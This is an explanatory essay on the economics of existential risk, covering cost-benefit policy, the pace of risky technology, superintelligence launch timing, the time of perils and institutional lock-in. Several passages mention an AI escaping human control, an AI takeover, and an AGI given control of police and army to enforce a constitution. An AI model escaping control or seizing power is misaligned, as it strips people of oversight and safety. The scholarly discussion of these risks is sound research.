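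Shulman and Thornley care about the distant future, but they want longtermists to argue for ordinary cost-benefit analysis in politics. If the loss of all future generations were an overwhelming moral loss, a government should impose almost any burden on its citizens to make extinction slightly less likely. It might cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies, or pay researchers to stop working on useful technologies that carry a tiny risk. Voters would soon remove a government that did this. Policies based on cost-benefit analysis would require people to spend little more than they would pay for their own safety, and American agencies already have to use this analysis for major regulations.

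Shulman and Thornley also argue that a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist one. The best measures against AI and pandemic risks pass a cost-benefit test, so the extra money spent under a longtermist policy would go to worse measures, which achieve even less once the best ones are in place. This is plausible while governments spend so little, but they do not estimate how fast the returns fall. If some expensive measure, such as a long delay in developing AI, would remove a large share of the risk, the longtermist policy could reduce risk by much more.

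For refuges, Shulman and Thornley propose counting what citizens would willingly pay for the sake of future people. If Americans would give an average of $5 a year each, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year. Some evidence suggests that people could come to care more. In one survey, 23 percent thought extinction was uniquely bad compared with a disaster that kills almost everyone. The share rose to 50 percent when the researchers asked respondents to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77 percent when they told respondents to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. If citizens remain unwilling to pay, Shulman and Thornley think longtermists should keep trying to persuade them, but should not press the government to build the refuges anyway.

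## Developing a dangerous technology faster or slower

Shulman and Thornley's package would protect people against hazards that already exist or are on their way. Governments can also change how soon a hazard arrives, by funding or restricting the research behind it. To judge such a policy, one has to compare the whole faster pathway with the whole slower one, because other dangers continue while people wait. Stagnation isn't safe in a world that already has nuclear weapons, although according to Trammell and Aschenbrenner, a growing literature on growth and existential risk treats it as perfectly safe.

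### Less time in a dangerous state

Suppose humanity has to pass through a stage when many people can engineer a pathogen but few places can detect one quickly. The hazard rate is 0.5 percent a year, and at the present pace of research the stage lasts 40 years. The cumulative hazard is 0.20, so humanity has an 82 percent chance of getting through. If all research goes twice as fast, the stage lasts 20 years and the chance rises to 90 percent.

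Trammell and Aschenbrenner generalise this by adding up the hazard over levels of technology instead of over years. If the hazard rate δ depends only on the level of technology A, the cumulative hazard is

∫ δ(A) / (speed of progress at A) dA.

Going faster through any stretch of technology therefore lowers the total risk. People may see the hazard rate rise at first, because faster progress can bring the world to a more dangerous level sooner, but the world would have reached that level anyway and will now leave it sooner.

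The argument assumes that the world can eventually become safe. If the hazard rate never falls far enough, catastrophe is certain eventually, and a temporary burst of progress can't make it more likely. The burst may still bring the catastrophe forward, which matters a good deal to people alive now. Stopping progress would not prevent catastrophe either, because the hazard rate would stay above zero forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its state in 1924. The hazard rate may have been much lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear stand-offs of the past century again.

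The general result also requires everything that affects the hazard to speed up together. In one of the paper's counterexamples, the hazard rate is the level of technology multiplied by (1 + t)^−2, a factor that falls on a fixed schedule as safety policies and tools improve. If technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the cumulative hazard is 2 and humanity has a 14 percent chance of lasting. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the cumulative hazard grows without limit and the chance is zero. So the general result does not justify a policy that speeds up pathogen engineering while vaccine regulators work at their old pace. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that promoting vaccines and discouraging dangerous techniques may well reduce the risk of pandemics more than changing the pace of all research.

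### Risk from the step itself

Suppose the danger comes from ten experiments, each with a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Humanity has a 90 percent chance of surviving them all, whether they take ten years or twenty, so doing them faster lowers that chance only if haste makes each one more dangerous. If doubling the speed also doubles the risk of each experiment, the chance of survival falls to 82 percent. Speed is dangerous in this case because the risk per year roughly quadruples when the speed only doubles. Stopping for good before the experiments begin would avoid their risk, but people would remain exposed to every other danger.

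Most technologies bring both state risk and transition risk. In the invented example below, total state risk is 0.16 at the present speed and is inversely proportional to speed. Total transition risk is 0.04 at the present speed and is proportional to speed.

| Speed of progress | State risk | Transition risk | Cumulative hazard | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the present speed | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.34 | 71% |
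| Present speed | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 82% |
| Twice as fast | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 85% |
| Four times as fast | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 82% |

Doubling the speed is best here. If the two risks at the present speed were swapped, halving it would be best. The best speed is never zero, because state risk accumulates without limit as progress slows to a halt. This is partly why Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive. Below that rate, faster growth makes people both richer and safer. But a government that knows the best speed is above zero still doesn't know whether its present speed is too slow or too fast.

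### Paying more for safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that the hazard rate could eventually fall, mainly because richer societies will pay more for safety. Existential risk might follow what economists call a Kuznets curve, rising at first and then falling as a society grows richer, as pollution may do. A poor society gains a lot from extra consumption, so it adopts dangerous technologies as they arrive. A rich society gains less from consuming more and has a better future to lose, so it will give up more consumption for safety, for instance by banning a risky process or paying for pandemic detection.

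In the December 2024 version of their model, a society with technology A could consume A but chooses to consume only a share x of it. The hazard rate is

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β, where β is greater than α, and δ̄ is a constant.

Suppose α = 1, β = 2, and technology improves a hundredfold. A society that consumes everything it can faces a hundred times the original hazard. If it consumes only a tenth of what it could, it is still ten times as rich as at the start, and the hazard is back at its original level. If it consumes a twentieth, it is five times as rich as at the start, and the hazard is a quarter of the original.

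How much a planner should give up depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At the best level of x, the benefit of a little more consumption just equals the expected loss from the added danger. In this model, that means

β × δ × V = C × u′(C),

where C is consumption, u′(C) is the utility of one more unit of it, and V is the value of the future to the planner. With the utility function that Growiec and Prettner use and a θ of 1.5, the right-hand side halves whenever consumption quadruples, while V levels off. The hazard rate therefore halves too, and under steady growth this is fast enough to keep the cumulative hazard finite. With a θ of 1, the hazard rate falls only in inverse proportion to time, which is too slow, and catastrophe is certain in the end. The planner need not care much about the distant future for the curve to turn down. Expecting faster growth later also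 justifies more caution now, because people have more to lose.

*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2024) lists some signs that rich countries already behave like this. For example, health takes a growing share of research spending, and the cost of complying with major health, safety and environmental rules has risen sharply since 1970. These trends are only indirect evidence about existential risk, because medicine mostly benefits the people who buy it, while survival is a global public good.

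According to a forum *Summary* of *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve the best argument for the time of perils hypothesis, but he rejects that argument. He objects that Aschenbrenner's original 2020 model treats consumption as the source of risk, whereas the most worrying risks probably come from new technology. If consumption doesn't cause those risks, the model gives no strong reason to expect them to fall.

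Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that their newer model withstands this criticism because its hazard rate rises with technology itself, regardless of consumption, unless policy changes. But much of Thorstad's doubt also applies to the assumption that β is greater than α. Under that assumption, a society that kept its consumption fixed while technology advanced would become steadily safer. If destructive technology improves too fast for this, β is less than α, and a society would have to grow poorer just to stop the hazard from rising. A commenter on Thorstad's forum post *existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* had a similar impression, that the 2020 model's conclusion depended mainly on safety research reducing risk exponentially and fast enough.

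The newer model also has a single planner, while the real world has rival governments and companies. Growiec and Prettner mention that a lack of coordination could stop the curve from turning down. A commenter in the 2019 forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* argued that fear of being conquered can lead countries to spend on war and dangerous technology no matter how much their citizens consume. Growth might then fund a faster arms race. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that acceleration can raise risk if policy fails badly enough, and an arms race seems a likely cause of such a failure.

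### Faster science and engineered pandemics

Clancy assesses whether speeding up science as a whole is worth the danger. He imagines a philanthropist whose grants make scientific institutions more effective. People become healthier and richer sooner, but terrorists also learn sooner how to build viruses deadlier than any in nature. The grants would be especially harmful if AI companies were about to produce a defence anyway, because they would bring forward only the weapon.

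The benefits are large. In Clancy's preferred model, the average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. For the dangers, he relies on a forecasting tournament in which 170 people, half of them superforecasters and half subject experts, debated 59 questions in groups and revised their answers. Their median estimates of the chance that an engineered pathogen kills more than 1 percent of humanity within a five-year period were:

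| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.25% | 1.5% | 4% |
| Subject experts | 1.22% | 8% | 10.25% |

If no pandemic can end civilisation, the benefits of faster science exceed the harms unless the new dangers kill an extra 0.15 percent of people a year, about 12 million in today's population. The experts' answers imply that the yearly chance of a pandemic from these dangers is about 0.36 percent between 2030 and 2050. At that rate, each one would have to kill about 42 percent of humanity on average to reach the threshold. Clancy finds that the benefits exceed the harms under both groups' forecasts, although the experts expect 20 times as many deaths a year as the superforecasters.

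The possibility of extinction makes the case much weaker. The answer then depends on how much the long-run future is worth and which group's forecast is right, as the break-even values for science showed earlier. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters' forecast.

The experts' forecasts suggest that the danger will pass. The yearly chance they imply falls from 0.36 percent before 2050 to about 0.05 percent afterwards, though medians for separate dates only roughly reflect any one expert's view. Faster science shortens the dangerous period if the danger falls because science produces better defences. But if it falls because of something that academic science doesn't affect, such as progress at AI companies, faster science only makes the period start earlier and last longer.

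### Superintelligence and people alive today

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when people alive today should want superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans. He compares developing it to having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone alive will die without it, most within decades. He deliberately leaves out future generations, whose interests led him in *Astronomical Waste* to accept delays of millions of years in exchange for reducing existential risk by one percentage point.

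In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average. A successful superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability p of killing everyone at once, people gain by launching now instead of never whenever

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, whenever p is below 97 percent. If it added only 20 years to their lives, the limit would be 33 percent. Growiec and Prettner's planner refused risks above 0.28 percent because AI in that model makes people richer without making them live longer, and the planner puts little value on extra wealth.

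People could also wait while researchers make the system safer. Let m₀ be the annual death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r the continuous rate at which safety work reduces p. Life expectancy is highest if people launch when p has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

After that, another year of waiting costs more in ordinary deaths than it gains in safety. Bostrom's formula gives these delays, in years:

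| Risk if launched now | Safety work removes 1% of the risk a year | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 20% | none | 0.7 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 50% | none | 9.4 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 14.3 | 13.8 | 4.6 | 1.9 |
| 95% | 31.4 | 15.5 | 4.8 | 2.0 |

If the initial risk is 50 percent and safety work reduces it by 10 percent a year, for example, people should wait 9.4 years before launching. The risk of launching falls to 19 percent by then, and each person has a 21 percent chance of dying during the wait. Their life expectancy is 910 years, compared with 700 if they launch at once. They don't need to wait long if safety work is very fast, and if it is very slow, waiting reduces the risk so little that they should launch immediately, even at a 50 percent risk.

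Other assumptions usually change these dates by years, not decades. A discount rate of 3 percent lengthens the 9.4-year wait to 11.3 years, because the distant centuries of extra life count for less. If life after launch is also twice as good, the wait shortens to 6.7 years. Aversion to gambling with one's remaining life lengthens it again. Old and sick people should generally want an earlier launch than young and healthy people, who are more likely to survive a delay.

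A more realistic model lets the speed of safety work change. Researchers can study only the predecessors of a capable system until it exists, but then they can test the system itself and use it to help with the work. Bostrom expects progress to be very rapid for the first few weeks or months after that, fast for perhaps another year, and then slower as the easier problems run out. In the simplest model, waiting is worthwhile only if safety work removes more than about 9 percent of the remaining risk each year when the risk is 20 percent, or more than 37 percent when the risk is 5 percent. A pause is therefore most useful just after the system becomes available, and it should end when progress slows.

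For many settings, the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years. If people can also control how soon the capability arrives, it is often best to hurry towards it, because the fastest safety work starts only once it arrives. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, where the system would otherwise be five years away, the best launch date is 1.3 years away. He calls this strategy "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Using safety tests to decide when to launch is better than setting any fixed date, provided that developers will actually wait if the system fails the tests.

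This two-phase strategy assumes that people who have hurried to build the system can then stop. A company only months ahead of its rivals may have little time to pause. Bostrom also warns that a badly designed moratorium could move the work to less careful countries or secret military projects, or become a permanent ban. Pausing is only one way to control the pace. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines the pacing of AI when it is uncertain how productive safety work will be.

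### What the surgery comparison leaves out

In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström fears that policymakers will use Bostrom's paper to justify haste. He objects that the paper counts only people alive today, and mostly their well-being instead of what they want. Many people care what happens to humanity after they die. He expects most people would find it absurd to weigh the prospect of living to 1,000 against even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030. The paper also doesn't discuss consent, which a surgeon needs from the patient. Häggström thinks nobody should build superintelligence unless a solid majority of the world's population agrees.

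Critics in an online discussion of the paper raised similar points. One noted that Bostrom allows p to stand for the share of people who die instead of the chance that everyone does. The simplest model would then favour killing 97 percent of humanity today if the other 3 percent could live for 1,400 years, because average remaining life expectancy would be 42 years instead of 40. Few people would accept this, and it is a serious problem for any rule based only on average life expectancy.

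Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the paper's viewpoint as the whole truth. He thinks it may be part of a sound moral view, so it is worth working out its implications, as he did for the impersonal view in earlier papers. He added that governments come closer to serving their living citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally. His critics answered that giving future people less weight is very different from not caring whether anyone comes after us. Häggström regards the narrow scope as a way for Bostrom to disown reckless conclusions. The paper says that it supports no particular policy, but its nautical slogan is easy to quote without that disclaimer.

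The paper argues that people's concern for their grandchildren favours waiting, while concern for their parents favours hurrying, so the two roughly cancel. This leaves out concern for people not yet born, and even a little of it makes a large difference. One reader modified the simplest model so that people would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for future generations. With an initial risk of 50 percent and progress of 10 percent a year, they would then wait almost 20 years instead of 9.4.

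The impersonal view would justify an even longer wait, because ordinary deaths during the delay are few compared with all future lives. Suppose other existential risks total 0.1 percent a year until a successful superintelligence ends them. With the same assumptions about safety work, humanity's chance of survival is highest if people wait about 38 years, until the risk of launching is below 1 percent. If the other risks total 1 percent a year, the best delay is about 17 years, so delay is less beneficial to a longtermist who thinks the world is already very dangerous.

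Delay is also worth less if an AI takeover would not destroy all the value of the future. MacAskill expects that an AI that took over would spread to the stars. If its civilisation were half as valuable as the one humans would have built, the best delay in the 0.1 percent case would fall from 38 years to 31. If it were nine tenths as valuable, the best delay would fall to 16 years. A substantial delay is therefore still best unless one is very optimistic about what AI systems would do with the universe.

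Another commenter objected to letting guesses about the next few million years outweigh the interests of billions of living people. This objection is a reason to use Bostrom's figures instead of the impersonal ones, but not always a reason to hurry. Someone who accepts the objection and thinks launching today would carry a 50 percent risk should still want to wait nine years if safety work can remove a tenth of the risk each year.

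## Does risk fall, and do effects last?

A vaccine, an asteroid defence or a pause in AI development protects a long future only if nothing else destroys that future soon afterwards. In Thorstad's simple model, something usually does, because the risk never falls. According to the time of perils hypothesis, the risk will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the present period. In a 2022 working paper, *Existential Risk Pessimism and the Time of Perils*, Thorstad worked out how much difference such a fall would make.

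### The value of reaching safety

Suppose the risk is r in each of N perilous centuries, starting with this one, and then drops to a much lower level for good. Let v be the value of one century and S the value of the whole future after the danger has passed. If the later risk is 0.1 percent a century, S is 999v. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f, without changing later risks, is worth

fv × (1 − (1 − r)^N) + f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × S.

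The part before the plus sign is the value gained during the perilous centuries. It can't exceed fv, so any large gain has to come from the part after it. The cut raises the chance of surviving this century by f × r, but humanity must then survive the other N − 1 perilous centuries before it reaches S.

With a risk of 20 percent per perilous century, a 10 percent cut in this century's risk is worth:

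| Later risk per century | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

(Thorstad's text gives 160v for a later risk of 0.1 percent, but his formula and table give 16v.) A tenfold fall in the later risk makes the cut ten times as valuable if the danger lasts two centuries, but makes almost no difference if it lasts fifty, because humanity has only about one chance in 56,000 of surviving the other 49 centuries.

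Changing these inputs can easily reverse a ranking. At a constant risk of 20 percent, removing a basis point of risk is at least as cost-effective as the best global health work only if it costs $50 billion or less. If the danger lasts two centuries and the later risk is 0.1 percent, the limit rises to $8 trillion, so Matheny's asteroid defence, at $4 trillion per basis point, is more cost-effective than global health work. It is still slightly more cost-effective if the danger lasts five centuries, when the limit is $4.1 trillion, but not if the danger lasts six, or if it lasts five and the later risk is 0.11 percent. Nobody can estimate either input that precisely. Better health systems are a safer choice for someone who accepts the conference survey's higher estimate of pandemic risk, because at $125 billion per basis point they are more cost-effective than the best global health work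 even if the danger lasts 22 centuries.

The inputs matter less when both strategies depend on the long future. The 10 percent cut adds 2.5 percent to the expected value of the future in every cell of the table, so it always adds more than a reform that makes every century 2 percent better. Ending the danger a century early adds much more than either. Shortening it from three centuries to two adds about 25 percent, because humanity avoids a century of high risk.

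### Reasons to expect risk to fall

People who think risk is high usually blame powerful new technology. Thorstad points out that future technology will probably be more powerful still, so the same reasoning suggests risk will rise. Anyone who expects it to fall needs a reason to think people will learn to control it. Besides the Kuznets curve, he considers growing wisdom and the settlement of space as possible reasons.

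The astronomer Carl Sagan thought humanity was in danger because its power had grown faster than its wisdom. Ord compares humanity to a young person who may acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad objects that neither Sagan nor Ord explains how this would reduce risk to a small fraction of its present level. Some countries already contain at least 5 percent of the world's people, so uniting the world would give their governments at most 20 times as many people to protect. Even if risk fell in proportion, it would fall only from 20 percent to 1 percent, the worst case in Thorstad's table. Governments could become more patient by appointing commissioners for future generations, but voters might reject a government much more patient than they are.

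Thorstad's factor of 20 only measures how much more a government would care about survival. Unity could also end wars and arms races between states, which might reduce risk by more. But he is right that nobody has explained how the world would unite, or how soon.

Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, which are unlikely to strike two planets at once. But natural risk is such a small share of Ord's total that removing it would make little difference. Thorstad doubts that a Mars colony could hold out against an AI that had taken over the Earth, and suspects that people able to release a deadly pathogen on Earth could also send it to Mars. Settlements many light years apart would have years to prepare for a disaster spreading from elsewhere, but such settlements are millennia away.

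How much settling other planets reduces extinction risk depends crucially on whether the settlements would fail independently. If ten planets each had an independent 20 percent chance of dying out in a century, the chance of losing all ten would be about one in 10 million. If there were also a 1 percent chance of a disaster that reached every planet, the total risk would stay just above 1 percent however many more planets people settled.

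Thorstad leaves aside the argument that advanced AI will end the danger, because he thinks it raises too many questions for one paper. This is a large gap, since many people who expect risk to fall expect AI to reduce it. They think risk is high mainly because an AI might escape human control. In their view, an aligned AI would prevent this and then protect people from other dangers too.

Rethink Priorities, a research group that compares charitable causes, divides the full case for this view into 18 premises. Six are about present dangers, five about whether AI can end them, five about whether the future will be good, and two about ethics. To end these dangers, an aligned AI must be able to deal with every other existential risk and stop any misaligned AI. It must also stay aligned indefinitely, withstand any unforeseen danger, and never fall under the control of people who would misuse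 it. Each premise is doubtful. For instance, preventing engineered pandemics might require more surveillance than people will accept, and AI might speed up arms races.

If all 18 premises were necessary and independent, someone who gave each a 75 percent chance should give the whole case a 0.56 percent chance. At 50 percent each, the whole case would have a 0.00038 percent chance. Rethink Priorities offers these numbers only as an illustration, because the premises are related and some may be unnecessary. For example, an AI that can control pandemics is more likely to be able to control another AI. But the group still thinks a low probability is reasonable for this version of the time of perils.

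Only the five premises about ending the danger concern whether risk will fall. If each has a 75 percent chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 24 percent. Suppose that if they are all true, the danger lasts two centuries and risk then drops to 0.1 percent, and that otherwise risk stays at 20 percent forever. The 10 percent cut is then worth about 3.9v, compared with 0.1v if risk were certain to stay at 20 percent. Even a 0.6 percent chance that risk will fall this way would double the 0.1v. Doubt about the time of perils therefore greatly reduces the value of survival, but only someone almost certain that risk will stay high can ignore the possibility of a safe future.

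### More than one peril

The danger might also return. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, another Rethink Priorities report, extends the model to include several "great filters", periods of unusually high extinction risk with safer periods between them. The time of perils is the case with one filter. The extended model works in years instead of centuries and lets a cut in risk last for any number of years.

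In his worked example, risk is 0.2229 percent a year for a century (20 percent in total) and 0.01 percent a year afterwards, and the universe ends after 10,000 years. Without any action, the future has an expected value of about 5,116.5 years of a world like today's. Halving the risk for the first five years raises this to 5,145.2, a gain of 28.6 years.

Hardly any project could halve all extinction risk, so Muñoz Morán also calculates the value of removing one ten-thousandth of it. He combines four patterns of risk with five ways in which the value of a year might change over time. If the cut lasts five years, some of the results, again in years of a world like today's, are:

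| Pattern of risk | Value stays flat | Value grows linearly | Value grows with the cube of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0005 | 0.0027 | 0.34 |
| Gradual decline | 0.0005 | 0.0031 | 0.56 |
| One period of peril | 0.0089 | 0.91 | 54,600 |
| Two great filters | 0.0073 | 0.74 | 44,100 |

Growth in value makes the largest difference. With one period of peril, the cut in risk is worth about six million times as much if value grows with the cube of time as it is if value stays flat. Falling risk also matters more when value grows. Replacing constant risk with a single period of peril multiplies the value of the cut by 18 if value stays flat, and by about 160,000 under cubic growth. A gradual decline in risk raises the value of the cut much less, because humanity probably dies out before it becomes safe.

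Adding a second filter, meaning one more dangerous period that humanity has to survive, reduces the value of the cut in risk by only 18 or 19 percent. Someone who expects further dangers can therefore still value survival highly, provided there are only a few.

The later risk in these scenarios is still about 1 percent a century. At that rate, humanity's chance of lasting another million years is about one in 10^43. So someone who expects lasting safety should think the figures for one period of peril are far too low.

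Muñoz Morán also varies persistence, which in his model is the number of years an action keeps risk lower. A law restricting computing power for AI might last five years, until a new government repeals it, while a shield against asteroids might work for thousands. With one period of peril and flat value, extending a cut in risk from five years to 50 makes it ten times as valuable. Extending it from 50 years to 500 makes it only slightly more than twice as valuable, because most of the danger passes within the first century. If there are two filters, a cut that lasts 2,000 years also covers the second and is worth 22 percent more than with one filter.

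He guesses that persistence rarely exceeds 50 years, because few actions reduce risk both greatly and for a long time. Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?*, a summary of his results, calls for better evidence on how long the effects of different actions last. A 50-year limit would be less of a problem if the time of perils hypothesis were right. With one period of peril and flat value, a cut in risk that lasts 50 years has 43 percent of the value of one that lasts 500 years.

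### Events that cancel an effect

A vaccine stockpile may reduce risk for only five years. But if it prevents extinction in the third year, humanity may survive long after the doses expire. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney models how long such an effect lasts.

Tarsney considers strategies that try to put the world into a better state and keep it there. A later event may cancel the effect by ending the better state. For example, a war may destroy the civilisation that a vaccine saved. An event may also cancel the effect by bringing the better state about anyway, as when another intelligent species evolves after human extinction. Tarsney assumes that cancelling events happen at a constant rate after the first thousand years. According to a *Summary* published by the Global Priorities Institute, he does this partly for simplicity and partly to avoid favouring the long-term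 case.

Suppose an action raises the chance that civilisation exists in a thousand years by p. If civilisation produces a constant value V per year after that, and cancelling events happen at a rate c per year, the action is worth

p × V / c.

Tarsney asks whether spending $1 million to reduce existential risk does more good than spending it on public health, where it would buy 10,000 healthy years of life. He bases that figure on GiveWell's estimate that vitamin A supplements could save a life for about $3,000.

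If ten billion people stay on Earth, the break-even rate is one million times p. On Millett and Snyder-Beattie's highest survey estimate, each $1 million of their health programme removes about eight parts in ten billion of the extinction risk. If it raises the chance of lasting a thousand years by the same amount, the long-term case fails when cancelling events happen more often than once every 1,250 years. With their lower power-law estimate, the threshold is once every 500,000 years.

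The case is stronger if people settle other stars. Tarsney's break-even rate is then the 1.34 percent a century mentioned earlier, or about one cancelling event every 7,500 years. When value grows with the cube of time, the expected value of survival is proportional to 1/c^4, where c is the rate of cancelling events, so halving c multiplies that value by 16. A one-in-1,000 chance that c is a tenth of the best estimate adds ten times as much expected value as the best estimate does.

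In a talk about the paper, Tarsney concluded that the long-term case was mostly robust in his model. But he added that much of the expected value may come from very small probabilities of enormous payoffs, which some people think should not determine what we do.

Tarsney's model applies to institutions as well as survival, but with different rates. An institution might be much easier to lose than a civilisation, or much more likely to have arisen anyway. He thinks the main obstacle is lack of knowledge. Someone who knew the true odds of every outcome could find actions with lasting benefits, perhaps writing a book of instructions with enough correct predictions to convince world leaders. People today don't know which institutions will last or how to protect them.

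### Fading or lock-in

Grilo (2024), in *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, argues that even the benefits of preventing extinction probably fade. If an action makes extinction by 2050 less likely, some other outcome must become more likely. Grilo expects most of that probability to shift to slightly better outcomes, such as humanity dying out a little later, and very little to a vast future in space. He compares this to a pen that is missing from his desk after ten minutes, which is far more likely to be elsewhere in his home than millions of kilometres away. The measurable effects of health and development programmes also fade over time, which he takes as evidence against permanent effects in general.

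One commenter replied with the example of a healthy 22-year-old stranded on a desert island who must make a dangerous week-long voyage to reach safety. Surviving the voyage would probably give them decades more to live, not just another week. Owen Cotton-Barratt also replied that preventing a death usually adds a lot to life expectancy, however short the period of danger, unless the person would die moments later anyway.

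Either side could be right, depending on how many perilous centuries lie ahead. In Thorstad's model, if an action saves humanity this century, the chance of then reaching the safe future is (1 − r)^(N−1), where r is the risk per century and N is the number of perilous centuries. With two perilous centuries at 20 percent risk, that chance is 80 percent, as in the shipwreck example. With fifty, it is about one in 56,000, so nearly all the benefit goes to worlds that end soon afterwards, as Grilo expects. But his argument needs more than the observation that similar outcomes are usually more likely. In one illustration, the increase in probability shrinks exponentially with the number of future lives, so the added value from a future of 10^52 lives is about 10 to the power of −6 × 10^51. No evidence about health programmes or past societies could justify confidence in a number that small.

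By contrast, MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that several events this century could have effects as lasting as extinction, partly because new technology could remove the main reasons that societies change. Those reasons are that rulers die, their successors want different things, and outsiders or inventions disrupt rulers' plans.

His clearest example is a constitution enforced by artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly any intellectual task. A dominant government could build an AGI whose goal was to enforce the constitution, and give it control of the police and army. The government would store copies of the AGI in many places so that no single accident could destroy every copy. As the system learned and changed, people could reload the original to check that later versions still had the same goal. Two countries could use similar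 methods to enforce a treaty, provided each could verify what the other's AI would do.

Values could also last in other ways. Rulers might live indefinitely, perhaps as digital minds, or design later generations to share their views. People might alter their own minds so they could never abandon a religion or political party. MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover. In Forethought's summary *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he adds that he is not very confident that such events will occur.

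An institution, like humanity, can last forever only if its hazard rate falls fast enough. If its chance of collapse is 1 percent a year for the first 50 years and halves every 50 years after that, it has a 37 percent chance of lasting forever. So an institution that is fragile now can still become permanent if its defences improve quickly enough. MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, calls this kind of process "lock-in escape velocity". Leaders who are secure for a short time could use that time to find ways of staying secure for longer.

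MacAskill also doubts that the effects of extinction are as permanent as they seem. He thinks that even if no other species on Earth replaced humans, there is around a 50 percent chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe. If the replacement civilisations were as good as ours, preventing human extinction might be worth about 75 percent less than if nobody replaced us.

AI may strengthen the case for improving institutions as well as the case for survival. An AI that could keep existential risk low for a million years would have to stay aligned, resist misuse and defeat its rivals throughout that time. An AI that enforced a constitution for that long would need much the same abilities, so someone who relies on AI to end the time of perils can't easily dismiss lock-in as science fiction. But the prospect of lock-in justifies funding a particular reform today only if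 the reform would affect what AI eventually enforces and there is good reason to think the result would be better.

### Evidence on risk and persistence

Humanity's long survival suggests that natural risks are low, but it provides little evidence about the risk from technologies that are only decades old. Surviving longer will provide some evidence, but slowly. Suppose someone starts by considering every level of risk per century from 0 to 100 percent equally likely. They should estimate a one-in-two chance of extinction in the first century, one in three in the second if humanity survives the first, and one in four in the third if it survives both. Their estimate falls even if the true risk is constant, so a falling estimate doesn't have to mean that the world has become safer.

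Records of particular dangers would be more useful. People could track laboratory accidents, nuclear false alarms, and how long it takes to develop a vaccine against a new pathogen. If defences improved faster than weapons for several decades, that would support the time of perils hypothesis, though it would provide little evidence about technologies that nobody has built yet.

For institutions, researchers could compare places that narrowly adopted a reform with places that narrowly rejected it, and check how much of the difference remained after 10, 50 and 100 years. This would show how often reforms were repealed and how often other places caught up. Studying only famous religions or constitutions would make persistence look more common than it is, because people tend to forget the ones that disappeared.

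Forecasting records give little support to claims about specific effects centuries from now. Tarsney cites research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which the accuracy of expert political predictions fell towards chance over about five years, but stayed above it. Tarsney knows of no collection of forecasts extending more than a century ahead. This is a stronger objection to a detailed plan for an institution than to the claim that extinction would last, because predicting that an extinct species will stay extinct requires no political forecasting.

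Researchers can also test whether an AI keeps its goals through repeated retraining, and whether rival parties can verify what the AI will enforce. Repeated failures would make both AI-enforced lock-in and AI-provided safety less plausible. Success would be weaker evidence, because ten years without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of 1 percent a year. At that rate, the system would probably fail within a century.

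## What a small action is worth when outcomes change in steps

On Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures, their package costs $400 billion and removes ten basis points of risk, or one for every $40 billion. If every dollar in the package did the same amount of good, a $4 million donation would remove a ten-thousandth of a basis point. But a network that looks for new pathogens in sewage may catch outbreaks in time only once it covers most large cities, and a treaty may need a minimum number of ratifications before it binds anyone. A small sum can do far more than its share of the total near a causal threshold like these, but may do almost nothing far from one.

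### The chance of making the difference

Suppose humanity avoids a catastrophe only if total effort reaches some level L, which nobody knows. Other people will supply an amount E, and a donor can add s. If L is no higher than E, humanity is safe without the donor. If L is higher than E + s, the catastrophe happens anyway. The donation matters only if L lies in between, so it is worth

V × P(E < L ≤ E + s),

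where V is the value of avoiding the catastrophe and P is the probability of what stands in the brackets. In words, a small addition is worth the stakes times the probability that the required level lies in the stretch it adds.

Let the required level follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of 100 units and a standard deviation of 5. There is then about a two-in-three chance that it lies between 95 and 105. More effort raises the chance of success by these amounts, in percentage points:

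| Effort already made | Next unit adds | Next 20 units add | Average per unit over those 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.004 | 50 | 2.5 |
| 90 | 1.3 | 95 | 4.8 |
| 95 | 5.3 | 84 | 4.2 |
| 100 | 7.9 | 50 | 2.5 |
| 110 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 0.1 |

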